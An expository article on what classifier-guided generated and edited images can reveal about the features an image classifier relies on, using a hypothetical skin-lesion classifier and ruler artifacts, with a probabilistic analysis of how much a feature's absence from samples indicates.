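# What generated samples can and cannot show about the features a classifier uses

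## What does it mean for a classifier to use a feature?

A classifier is a model that maps an input to a score or probability for each class in a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that grade photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, which compute their scores with millions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule that turns a picture into a score. A hospital can therefore know how often its classifier is right but know very little about what in a picture affects the score.

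One way to find out which features a classifier uses is to have a second model, a generator, draw or edit pictures under the classifier's guidance, and then examine the results. A procedure that uses generated or edited inputs this way is a generative probe. If nearly all the pictures it produces for "malignant" have ragged borders, ragged borders probably raise the classifier's score for "malignant". A property that never appears is harder to interpret, partly because "the classifier uses this property" can mean several things, and in practice it can be true in one sense but false in another.

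### Classifiers, features and realistic inputs

*Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) treats an image with D pixel values as a point in a D-dimensional space, and a classifier as a function from that space to the log probabilities of K classes. It defines a feature as another function on the same space that returns a single number, such as the aspect ratio of an ellipse or the volume of a brain structure in a scan. For most purposes, it is enough to define a feature more loosely as a property of an input that a person can name and check.

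Suppose a hospital has a skin-lesion classifier that returns a probability of malignancy. In some of its training photographs, a dermatologist had laid a small ruler beside the lesion to record its size. Doctors may well use a ruler more often when a lesion worries them. The hospital wants to know whether its classifier responds to ruler marks.

The data distribution is the pattern of which inputs occur in reality and how often. For the hospital, it covers the range of skin tones, cameras and lesion types that its clinics see, and the share of photographs that include a ruler. Almost all possible images are meaningless static, and realistic ones fill only a tiny part of the image space, called the data manifold. Editing a realistic image can easily move it off the manifold by accident. *Measuring Feature Dependency* illustrates this with white ellipses on a black background. If someone tries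 to change an ellipse's aspect ratio by shifting the pixels in whatever direction changes the measured ratio fastest, the measured ratio changes but the picture stops looking like an ellipse. A classifier will still score the picture, because it scores any input of the right size, but that score is poor evidence about how it behaves on real ellipses.

### How generators produce samples

A generator is a model that learns from a dataset to produce new inputs like those in the dataset. The usual generator for text is a language model, and the two best-known families for images are GANs and diffusion models.

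A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks. The first, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The second, the discriminator, estimates whether an image came from the real dataset or from the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell the two sources apart and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator more often rates its images as real. After training, the generator can produce a sample without the discriminator, in a single run on new random numbers. Some GANs leave out whole kinds of images that their training data contain, a failure called mode collapse.

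A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to real images and adjust a network to estimate the added noise from the noisy image. Sampling starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the sampling program subtracts a little of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens of steps or more, until an image remains. Because the image forms gradually, a classifier can influence it during sampling.

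Much of the research on editing existing images uses a simpler model, the autoencoder. It compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from them. Changing the numbers before rebuilding changes the image.

### Three claims about use

When someone says that the hospital's classifier "uses" rulers, the claim might be any of these:

1. Across real photographs, the malignancy score correlates with the presence of a ruler.
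2. Adding or removing a ruler in realistic photographs, while everything else stays fixed, changes the score.
3. Adding or removing a ruler in some image, however odd, changes the score.

The first claim is about correlation, and the other two are about reliance. A classifier relies on a feature if its output changes when only that feature changes. This reliance is in-distribution when the inputs resemble the data and off-distribution when they don't.

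The hypothetical classifier's scores can correlate with the presence of a ruler even if it doesn't rely on rulers. Suppose it uses only the size of the lesion, and gives 0.8 to large lesions and 0.2 to small ones. Among 100 photographs, 50 show large lesions, 40 of them with a ruler, and 50 show small lesions, 10 of them with a ruler. The average score is then 0.68 for photographs with a ruler and 0.32 for those without, because rulers appear more often with large lesions. Erasing every ruler would not change any score.

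Trained networks can behave like this too. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then flipped the colour of each test bar and left its position and width alone. With enough training data, the network gave the same answer for both colours. TCAV, an explanation method that they class as correlation-based, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum. Their own measure is the average change in the classifier's output f when an intervention sets a concept C to present rather than absent in images I from a process g:

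$$\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

The "do" marks an intervention, which means setting the concept by hand rather than selecting images that already have it. For colour in the bar experiment, the result was zero. The subscript g matters because the result depends on which images we average over.

Two classifiers' scores may also move together under edits when the attributes are only weakly correlated in the data. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) studied a set of facial-attribute classifiers in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*. They used an autoencoder to edit portraits until one classifier's score fell substantially, then checked whether the other classifiers' scores changed too. "Male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but edits aimed at one had little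 effect on the other. Edits did move the scores for "pointy nose" and "smiling" together, although these attributes are only weakly correlated in the labels and predictions. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier introduced this second relation. That is plausible, but an autoencoder that cannot sharpen a nose without also altering the mouth would produce much the same result.

A classifier can use a feature on inputs outside the distribution without using it on any inside. Suppose the hypothetical classifier adds 0.5 to its malignancy score when ruler marks cover more than half the picture, and otherwise ignores them. No clinic produces such photographs, and adding an ordinary ruler to an ordinary photograph doesn't change the score. The classifier therefore uses ruler marks on some possible inputs, but not on realistic ones.

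*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a numerical example of the same situation, comparing a model with an altered version of it. Both make zero error on test data and behave identically on the data manifold, but they differ off it. The paper applied interventional Shapley values, a method that divides a model's output among its input features and also evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of them. The method ranked feature 1 as the most important at every data point for the original model, but ranked feature 2 above feature 1 at more than half of the points for the altered model. Researchers disagree about which sort of reliance an explanation should report, as the title of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) suggests.

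### One photograph or many

The criterion "changing the feature on realistic inputs changes the score" doesn't specify how many inputs must be affected. Goyal and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single image, from global ones, which concern a whole class, and their measure is global. An average can hide a classifier's reliance on a feature. If a ruler raises the score by 0.2 on half of the photographs and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the classifier relies on the ruler in every photograph. Averaging also dilutes a large effect on a rare kind of photograph.

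Cohen and colleagues examined two portraits that the "pointy nose" face classifier had scored as positive. In one, lowering the pointy-nose score also lowered the score for smiling, and in the other it did not. Someone who had examined only the second portrait would have found no link between the two scores. So a statement that a classifier does or does not use a feature needs to specify a set of inputs, and a hospital that cares about rare mistakes should look at more than the feature's average effect over that set.

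### Information that is present but idle

A network can also carry information about a feature in its activations without that information affecting the output. Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, in the narrower sense of a small model trained to predict a property from a larger model's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this information may be left over from earlier processing and that later computation may never use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to form hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm.

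Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that the information a probe can read from a network can differ from the information the network uses. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes a vector of numbers for each, to count between one and ten black shapes. To test what the network used, they ran it on two images with different counts, copied the vector for one patch from the first run into the second, and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a simple probe could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same probe recovered little about the count, but copying a patch's vector could change the answer from one to two. The experiment used one small network and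 20 pairs of artificial images, so it cannot show how common this mismatch is.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for probes of behavioural states. Removing internal features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used.

Images of skin lesions contain information about rulers that a network can learn to detect. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) annotated 3,466 images by hand for seven artifacts, including rulers, and trained a separate network to detect each one. On one of their two datasets, the ruler detector reached an AUC of 98.2%, meaning it ranked a random image with a ruler above a random image without one about 98% of the time. With 90% of the pixels hidden, the AUC was still 88.1%. These results do not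 show whether a network trained to diagnose cancer will depend on rulers, and the correlations between the artifacts and malignancy were modest. But when Bissoto and colleagues exaggerated those correlations in the training data and reversed them in the test data, an ordinary diagnostic network's AUC fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. The network had evidently learned to use some of the artifacts when they helped predict malignancy in training, though the experiment does not show whether rulers were among them.

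Heatmaps of the "important" regions in a picture cannot safely replace intervention either. Many pictures in HAM10000, a widely used collection of lesion images, have a bright measuring ruler in the upper-right corner. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that a popular heatmap method consistently highlights this ruler, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. If that is right, the method might highlight the ruler whether or not the classifier's score depends on it.

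### Two hundred pictures without a ruler

The worry about rulers has experimental support. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested a market-approved melanoma classifier on 130 lesions, 107 of them benign moles, first without a scale bar and then with each of six manufacturers' bars digitally added. Without a bar, the classifier correctly labelled 87.9% of the moles as benign. With four of the six bars, that figure fell to between 0% and 43.9%, so in the worst case the classifier called every mole malignant. Because the lesions were the same throughout, this is good evidence that the classifier relied on those bars, and the images could plausibly turn up in a clinic. The other two bars caused no significant drop, so "ruler" may be too broad a name for the feature it uses.

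Now suppose the hypothetical hospital has no such experiment. Its engineers connect the classifier to an image generator, steer the generator towards images that score high for malignancy, and collect 200 of them. The images show dark patches, uneven colour and ragged borders, but no rulers. Someone concludes that the classifier does not use rulers.

It is a natural thing to say, but the batch contains no pair of pictures that differ only in a ruler, so nobody has yet observed what a ruler does to the score. At least four explanations would account for what the engineers found:

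1. The classifier does not respond to rulers, and the remark is correct.
2. The generator cannot draw rulers, or draws them so seldom that a batch of 200 would probably lack them whatever the classifier did.
3. The generator can draw rulers and the classifier would reward them, but the search settled on other pictures with high scores and missed the ones with rulers.
4. The classifier responds to rulers only in images unlike any that the generator produces.

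## How do generative probes produce their samples?

The hospital's engineers collected their 200 pictures by guided sampling, which steers an image generator, in this case towards high malignancy scores. They could have used other kinds of generative probe. Activation maximisation searches for one input with the highest score it can find. Counterfactual editing starts from an existing photograph and changes it until the classifier's decision flips. A named-feature test adds or removes a feature the engineers chose in advance, such as a ruler, and compares the scores. These procedures solve different mathematical problems, so a ruler can be missing from their results for different reasons.

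### Activation maximisation

Early versions of activation maximisation had no generator. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for the image I that solves

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

Here S_c(I) is the classifier's raw score for class c. The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from a blank image and computes the gradient, which gives how fast the score would rise for a slight increase in each pixel's value. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. Training a network uses the same method, but changes the weights instead of the image.

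Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score rather than the probability because a search can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the scores of the others. If the hospital's engineers maximised the probability of malignancy, they might get a picture that merely lacks the signs of a benign mole.

Nothing in this objective keeps the picture on the data manifold, so the search can easily find an image that scores very high and looks like nothing at all. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, therefore put a generator G between the search and the classifier. G turns a list of numbers, the code y, into an image. The search now looks for the code that solves

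$$\arg\max_{y} \; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$$

where Φ_h is the output of the chosen unit in the classifier, for example the unit for "malignant". The gradient runs back from that unit through the image to the code, and only the code changes. The search can then reach only the images that G can draw. This makes the results far more realistic, but if no code gives a ruler, no amount of searching will produce one.

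Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such pictures show what the classifier responds to or only what the generator tends to produce. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then ran the search on all three with the same generator. The pictures for the altered classes came out cut up, miscoloured or washed out, so a generator trained on ordinary photographs could produce some unnatural features when the classifier responded to them. But the generator produced poor faces of people and animals, so it can't be assumed to reproduce every feature a classifier uses.

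A further experiment in the same paper examined why the search for "school bus" tended not to produce a whole bus in a standard pose. Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed this view, compared with 31% for "table lamp", where the search did produce the standard view. Nguyen and colleagues moved the standard views of the bus into a separate class and trained a new classifier. For the new class, the same generator drew entire buses with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore already draw whole buses, and they were most likely absent before because the original "school bus" unit had learned mostly from a mix of other views.

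Running the search many times may add little variety. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, found that the earlier method often produced the same kind of picture from different random starts. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of a single plant against a green background. The nine real photographs that activated the unit most strongly looked much the same, but the class as a whole was more varied. The search aims only for the highest activation, not for variety, so 200 runs on the skin-lesion classifier might produce only a handful of different images.

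Their remedy was to turn the search into something closer to sampling, with an update made of three parts:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + a\,\nabla_x \log p(x) + b\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) + \text{noise}$$

The term weighted by a makes the image more typical of images in general, and the term weighted by b moves it towards higher confidence in class y. The random noise keeps the process from settling on one image. With a at zero and no noise, this is the old unconstrained search. With all three terms and suitable step sizes, the process approximately draws samples in proportion to p(x) · p(y|x). The version that gave the best pictures applied the rule to the generator's code rather than to pixels. It used a noise setting of 10⁻¹⁷, so it was still nearly a search, but with a much better model of what images look like.

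### Guided sampling

Guided sampling takes that product as its target from the start. The aim is to draw images from the density

$$p_\gamma(x \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_G(x)\, p_C(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

where p_G(x) is how likely the generator is to draw image x on its own, p_C(y|x) is the probability the classifier gives to class y, and Z is a constant that makes the whole sum to one. The exponent γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 0 the classifier has no influence. Suppose the generator is equally likely to draw two pictures, and the classifier gives them malignancy probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. At γ = 1 the first is three times as likely to appear as the second, and at γ = 10 it is 59,049 times as likely.

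The simplest way to sample from this density is to draw pictures from the generator and keep each one with probability p_C(y|x)^γ. This works with any generator, including a language model, and needs only the classifier's scores. But it soon rejects nearly everything as γ grows. At γ = 10, it would keep a picture with a score of 0.3 about six times in a million. The method also shows that guidance only reweights what the generator already draws, so if the generator never draws rulers, the guided samples won't contain any.

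If a feature raises the classifier's score, then other things being equal it will be enriched, meaning that it appears in the samples more often than its base rate. But enrichment alone is only a correlation. The classifier that used only lesion size gave higher scores, on average, to photographs with rulers, and a generator guided by it would also produce more images with rulers if it had learned the link between rulers and large lesions.

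Diffusion models allow a cheaper method, because the classifier can influence the picture while it forms. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, start from pure noise x_T and replace each ordinary denoising step with

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t) + s\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_\phi(y \mid x_t),\; \Sigma_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

One step runs as follows:

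1. The diffusion network reads the noisy image x_t and returns a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner image that should come next.
2. The classifier reads x_t as well, and back-propagation gives the gradient of its log probability for class y.
3. The sampler multiplies that gradient by Σ and by a scale s, and adds the result to μ.
4. It draws x_{t−1} from a normal distribution with the shifted mean and the original variance.

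The shift occurs because the classifier's log probability is roughly linear near μ, with slope g. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a linear function moves its centre by Σg without changing its shape. The linear approximation improves as the steps get smaller. The scale s acts as γ because s · ∇ log p equals ∇ log p^s. The final samples follow the target density only approximately.

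The strength of the guidance, s, affects both how well the samples match the intended class and how varied they are. With s = 1 and a generator that had received no class labels, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look as if they belonged to it. At larger scales the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images looked right, though they were less varied. Recall, the fraction of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 at s = 1 to 0.44 at s = 10. Some kinds of photograph therefore disappear from the samples as the guidance gets stronger, and a ruler could disappear along with the kind of photograph that usually contains one.

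Strong guidance can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, often invisible changes that fool a classifier. But Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that following a classifier's gradient during sampling looks a lot like an adversarial attack on it.

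A probe's samples also depend on whether the generator takes class labels as input. Dhariwal and Nichol got their best images by guiding a generator that did, which makes sense when the goal is image quality. But a generator trained to draw "malignant" lesions would produce ragged borders, and perhaps rulers, even if the hospital's classifier used neither. To find out what the classifier contributes, the engineers would do better to guide a generator trained without labels, or at least to compare the generator's output with and without guidance.

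### Classifiers that have only seen clean images

The guided step applies the classifier to x_t, which is mostly noise for much of the process. The formula requires the probability that the finished image will belong to class y, given x_t. A classifier trained on clean photographs doesn't compute that probability, and its score and gradient on a very noisy image may have little to do with lesions. This does the most harm in the early steps, when large features of the image are easiest to change, such as whether something long and straight lies beside the lesion.

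Dhariwal and Nichol avoided this problem by training their classifiers on noised images, with the noise level as an extra input. Ho and Salimans conclude that one generally can't plug in a classifier that has already been trained. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) also trains the noise-aware classifier to resist adversarial attacks. Human raters clearly preferred the resulting images to those from ordinary classifier guidance.

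These are all good ways to make pictures, but the samples now reflect the new classifier, and the hospital wants to know about the old one. Its engineers could train the new classifier to copy the old one's scores, but two networks can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still respond differently to rulers. Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed, is even less useful here because it involves no separate classifier. It trains one diffusion model both with and without class labels and exaggerates the difference between the model's two predictions.

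The alternative is to keep the hospital's classifier and give it a clean image to read at every step. A diffusion network's estimate of the noise, ε_θ, already implies a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where ᾱ_t measures how much of the original signal survives at step t. This costs almost nothing extra. However, when the noise is heavy, many different pictures could lie beneath it, and the guess is roughly their average. An average of that sort is blurry, and the fine tick marks of a ruler are just what it would smear away. The sampler can instead run the denoising process all the way to the end at every step and show the classifier the result, which gives a much better image at many times the cost. Researchers worked out both options mainly in order to edit existing photographs.

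### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit answers the question "what is the smallest realistic change to this photograph that would alter the decision?" Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, write it as a constrained minimisation:

$$\arg\min_{\bar{x}} \; d(\bar{x}, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(\bar{x}) = \bar{y}, \;\; \bar{x} \in \mathcal{M}$$

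The original photograph is x, the edited one is x̄, and d measures the distance between them. The classifier F must assign x̄ to the target class ȳ, and x̄ must lie on the data manifold M. Since no one has an explicit formula for M, software usually drops these hard conditions and minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the target class and one for distance from the original.

If that sum has no penalty for unrealistic images, the image that minimizes it is often an adversarial example. Thiagarajan and colleagues show a less extreme failure, starting from a picture with some pixels missing. Without a term for staying near the manifold, the edited picture kept the hole, but the classifier still gave it the desired label. When the term was included, the edit filled in the hole.

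Even a perfect solution can leave out a feature that the classifier relies on heavily. Suppose a photograph of a mole has a malignancy score of 0.40 and the decision flips at 0.50. Darkening the mole's edge would add 0.12 to the score at a distance of 1 from the original, while adding a ruler would add 0.35 at a distance of 4. Darkening the edge is the smallest edit that flips the decision, so the generated sample contains no ruler, even though adding one would raise the score almost three times as much. The ruler's absence shows only that a smaller edit without it could flip the decision for this photograph.

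Current methods follow the pattern of three earlier ones. One of these, StylEx (2021), used a StyleGAN, a kind of GAN whose images people can adjust through a long list of "style" numbers. It trained the StyleGAN using the classifier's output, so that some of the style numbers would capture what changes the classifier's score. A user could then adjust one number at a time and watch the picture and the score.

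DiME introduced the diffusion version. It adds noise to the photograph and then denoises it under guidance, running a complete denoising at every step to give the classifier a clean image. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at around 1,800 steps for a single edit. FastDiME, a faster successor, gives the classifier a one-step guess at the clean image instead.

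ACE starts with an adversarial attack and uses a diffusion model to make the attack's changes more meaningful. It uses a first pass to identify which region to change, then a second pass to confine the edit to that region.

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides methods by how they use the generator. Some search the generator's latent codes for one whose picture flips the classifier's decision. These methods need gradients, which can nearly vanish as they pass back through the classifier and the generator. They also typically stop just past the classifier's boundary, where the picture may not look much like the new class. Other methods, such as StylEx, use the classifier's output to train the generator, so they often need a new generator for each classifier.

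LeapFactual itself uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which a network learns a velocity that carries random noise to data along a continuous path. Its training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\psi(t, z, c) - (z_1 - z_0) \big\rVert^2$$

Here z₀ is random noise, z₁ is the code of an image that the classifier has put in class c, and z is the point at time t on the path from z₀ to z₁. Once the network has learned the velocity v, running the flow backwards for the image's current class removes what is specific to that class. Cao and colleagues call this lifting. Running the flow forwards for another class, which they call landing, adds what is specific to the new class. The method doesn't require the classifier's gradient, so it works even when the "classifier" is a group of human annotators.

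The flow learns how the images the classifier labels malignant differ from those it labels benign. If rulers are more common in the first group, for whatever reason, the edit may well add a ruler even though the classifier doesn't use it. An added ruler is therefore not enough to show that the classifier relies on rulers, and it needs to be interpreted as carefully as a missing one.

FiRe, which Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, published in August 2026, stays closer to DiME but abandons the long denoising path. It mixes the photograph X₀ with random noise once, to a fixed level t:

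$$Z_t = (1-t)\,X_0 + t\,Z, \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A second network predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step. The classifier classifies the clean image, and its gradient, along with penalties for altering irrelevant content, is used to adjust the noisy image at the same noise level t. The cycle repeats until the target class reaches a set probability or the budget runs out. Zeng and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the "smile" attribute in small portraits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as the strongest recent competing method.

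FiRe also restricts where an edit can happen. At each step it finds the pixels with the largest influence on the target score, keeps only the largest connected patch of them, and widens that patch a little. This keeps changes small and local, as Zeng and colleagues intended. But suppose the skin-lesion classifier is sensitive both to the lesion and to a strip of bare skin near the corner where a ruler would go. If the lesion forms the larger patch, the edit begins there, and if changing the lesion is enough to flip the decision, FiRe stops before it has changed the corner. The absence of a ruler in the edited image is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier ignores rulers.

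C-VCE, a method from Oueslati and colleagues, puts a layer of named concepts inside the diffusion model and predicts the class from those concepts. When the user switches a concept on or off, the model redraws the relevant parts of the image. The built-in classifier is trained alongside the generator, which avoids the problem with noisy inputs. However, the method explains only this built-in classifier, so a hospital couldn't use it to learn about a classifier it already uses. Users are also limited to the listed concepts, so they can't switch on "ruler" if it isn't on the list.

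Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, also edit one component at a time, but can aim at an existing classifier. They encode the photograph with a large pre-trained image model, which gives a list of numbers z, and break z down into separate directions v_k that may correspond to things like hair colour. They then fit a simple linear copy of the classifier, with weights w, and for each direction compute the change that exactly reverses the copy's score:

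$$\delta = \frac{-2\,w^{\top} z}{w^{\top} v_k}\, v_k$$

A diffusion model turns the altered numbers back into a picture. The method makes a separate edit for every direction, so an easy change along one doesn't hide the others, as it can in ordinary minimisation. If the copy ignores a direction, wᵀv_k is close to zero and the formula gives a very large change, so a very large change is a sign that the copy makes little use of that direction. But the result depends on how closely the linear copy matches the real classifier, and on whether any direction corresponds to rulers.

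Bender and Morik's comparison suggests caution about all these methods. They trained a classifier to judge the brightness of a small square, on images where the brightness of the background nearly always predicted the answer. They counted an edit as successful only if it also changed the decision of a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the first, because an edit that exploits quirks in one network's weights will usually fail on another. DiME succeeded on 6.0% of images, ACE on none, FastDiME on 6.5% and their own method on 17.5%. The best of the other methods, the smooth counterfactual explorer, succeeded on 36.0%. This is one artificial dataset, and the methods may do better on photographs. Still, if most of the edits in a set fail, a feature's absence from them is very weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

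### Adding or removing a named feature

The remaining approach replaces the open-ended search with a test of a feature the engineers choose in advance. They make two versions of each picture, one with the feature and one without, then run the classifier on both and compare the scores. The classifier has no influence on how the pictures are made. Any optimisation is aimed at changing the feature while changing as little else as possible. Winkler and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with digitally added scale bars, which are easy to paste in without a generator. Other features, such as a person's age, are much harder to change by hand.

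Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, show how it works with a GAN. They train a small network, the shift predictor, which takes a code and a desired attribute value and returns a new code. The GAN draws a picture from each code, and the classifier labels both. Repeating this over many pictures gives two numbers. Writing A for the attribute and Y for the classifier's decision, with 1 for present or positive and 0 for absent or negative, they are

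$$\text{NEC} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 0} = 0 \mid A = 1, Y = 1), \qquad \text{SUF} = P(Y_{A \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 0)$$

In the hospital's case, necessity is the share of malignant verdicts on photographs with a ruler that would turn benign if the ruler were removed. Sufficiency is the share of benign verdicts on photographs without a ruler that would turn malignant if one were added. Both measures count only changes of verdict. If adding a ruler raised every benign photograph's score from 0.10 to 0.40, and the verdict changed at 0.50, sufficiency would be zero, so it is worth recording the scores too.

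The edits usually change more than the intended attribute. Alipour and colleagues note that this is true of their shift predictor, and they consider it an advantage because attributes go together in real faces. Such edits suit the question of what happens when a ruler appears along with everything that usually accompanies it. But reliance, as defined earlier, concerns the ruler alone, so measuring it requires edits that leave the lesion unchanged.

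It is at least clear whether anyone tested a named feature. If engineers compare photographs with and without rulers and the scores barely change, they have a direct result about rulers, to the extent that their edits are sound. They have no result about rulers if they test hair, ink and air bubbles but never think of rulers.

| Procedure | What it looks for | If no ruler appears |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | The input with the highest score | Not rewarded: the best picture the search found had no ruler |
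| Guided sampling | Realistic inputs, weighted towards high scores | Not enriched: rulers were no more common than without the classifier |
| Counterfactual edit | The smallest realistic change that flips the decision | Not needed for the flip: another change was enough |
| Named-feature test | The difference in score with and without a chosen feature | Not tested: nobody put a ruler in |

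## How much does a missing feature tell us?

None of the hospital engineers' 200 guided pictures contains a ruler. How surprising this is depends on how often rulers would appear if the classifier ignored them, and how often they would appear if rulers raised its score. Both frequencies follow from the target density of guided sampling. Real samplers don't match this density exactly, but we will first assume they do to keep the arithmetic simple.

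### How guidance changes a feature's frequency

Let q be the base rate of rulers, which is the share of the generator's pictures that contain one when the classifier has no influence. Guided sampling gives each picture x a weight of p_C(y|x)^γ. Write A for the average weight of the generated pictures that contain a ruler, and B for the average weight of those that don't. The pictures with rulers then hold qA of the total weight and the others hold (1 − q)B, so the share of guided samples with a ruler is

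$$q' = \frac{qA}{qA + (1-q)B} = \frac{q\,r}{1 - q + q\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{A}{B}$$

The same result looks simpler in odds:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = r \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Guidance multiplies the odds of a ruler by r. Rulers become more common when r is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1, and they stay as common as before when r = 1.

### Rare rulers and common rulers

Suppose the generator draws a ruler in one picture out of 1,000, and pictures with rulers get ten times the average weight of the rest. With q = 0.001 and r = 10, q′ is about 0.0099, so only about 1% of the guided samples contain a ruler even though the classifier strongly favours rulers. The probability that 100 samples contain none is (1 − 0.0099)^100, or 0.37.

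If the classifier ignores rulers and r is 1, the probability of seeing none in 100 pictures is 0.999^100, or 0.90. Dividing 0.90 by 0.37 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so the result is 2.5 times as probable if the classifier ignores rulers as if it rewards them. Someone who started at even odds should be about 71% confident that the classifier ignores rulers, so the 100 pictures are only weak evidence. The hospital's 200 pictures would give a ratio of about 6. If r is 10, the engineers would need about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one ruler.

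Suppose the generator puts a ruler in a fifth of its pictures. If rulers don't affect the classifier's score, about a fifth of the guided samples should also contain one, and the probability of finding none in 100 is 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. If we do find none, either rulers lower the score or something has gone wrong with the sampler.

The table gives the probability of no ruler in 100 guided samples for three base rates and three kinds of classifier.

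| Base rate q | Penalises rulers (r = 0.1) | Ignores rulers (r = 1) | Rewards rulers (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00007 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.0000000002 | effectively zero |

In this example, finding no rulers in the samples is most informative when the base rate of rulers is 1%. That result would be unsurprising if the classifier ignored rulers, and almost impossible if it rewarded them. At a base rate of 20%, the likelihood ratio favors ignoring over rewarding by an extremely large factor, but both explanations fit the result very poorly.

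A classifier could realistically count a ruler as evidence against malignancy. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros, 2022) reports the effect of pasting rulers into test photographs of skin lesions. For a classifier trained on real photographs, adding a ruler switched an average of 76 verdicts from malignant to benign and only 5 the other way. Winkler and colleagues had found the opposite effect with their scale bars. If the hospital's classifier behaves like the one in the 2022 study, steering a generator towards "malignant" will tend to remove rulers from the samples because the classifier responds to them, and the remark "it doesn't use rulers" would be wrong.

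### Why one ruler can outweigh hundreds of blanks

The formula for q′ also gives the evidence from a single picture. A picture without a ruler favours r = 1 over some larger r by a factor of

$$\frac{1-q}{1-q'} = 1 + q(r-1)$$

and a picture with a ruler favours the larger r by a factor of

$$\frac{q'}{q} = \frac{r}{1 + q(r-1)}$$

With q = 0.001 and r = 10, the factor is 1.009 for a picture without a ruler and 9.9 for a picture with one. Absence is much weaker evidence here because the feature is rare, and about 256 pictures without a ruler are needed to cancel the evidence from one picture with a ruler. With q = 0.2, the factors are 2.8 and 3.6, so absence and presence count about equally.

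One clear ruler in any sample proves that the generator can draw rulers, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't, however many samples we check.

Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem with missing evidence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, describes a "Probabilistic View" on which failing to find evidence counts against a hypothesis if the hypothesis made finding it highly likely. Brewer objects that researchers who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence, yet still appeal to its absence. Brewer argues instead that these appeals are justified because they prompt researchers to investigate auxiliary hypotheses.

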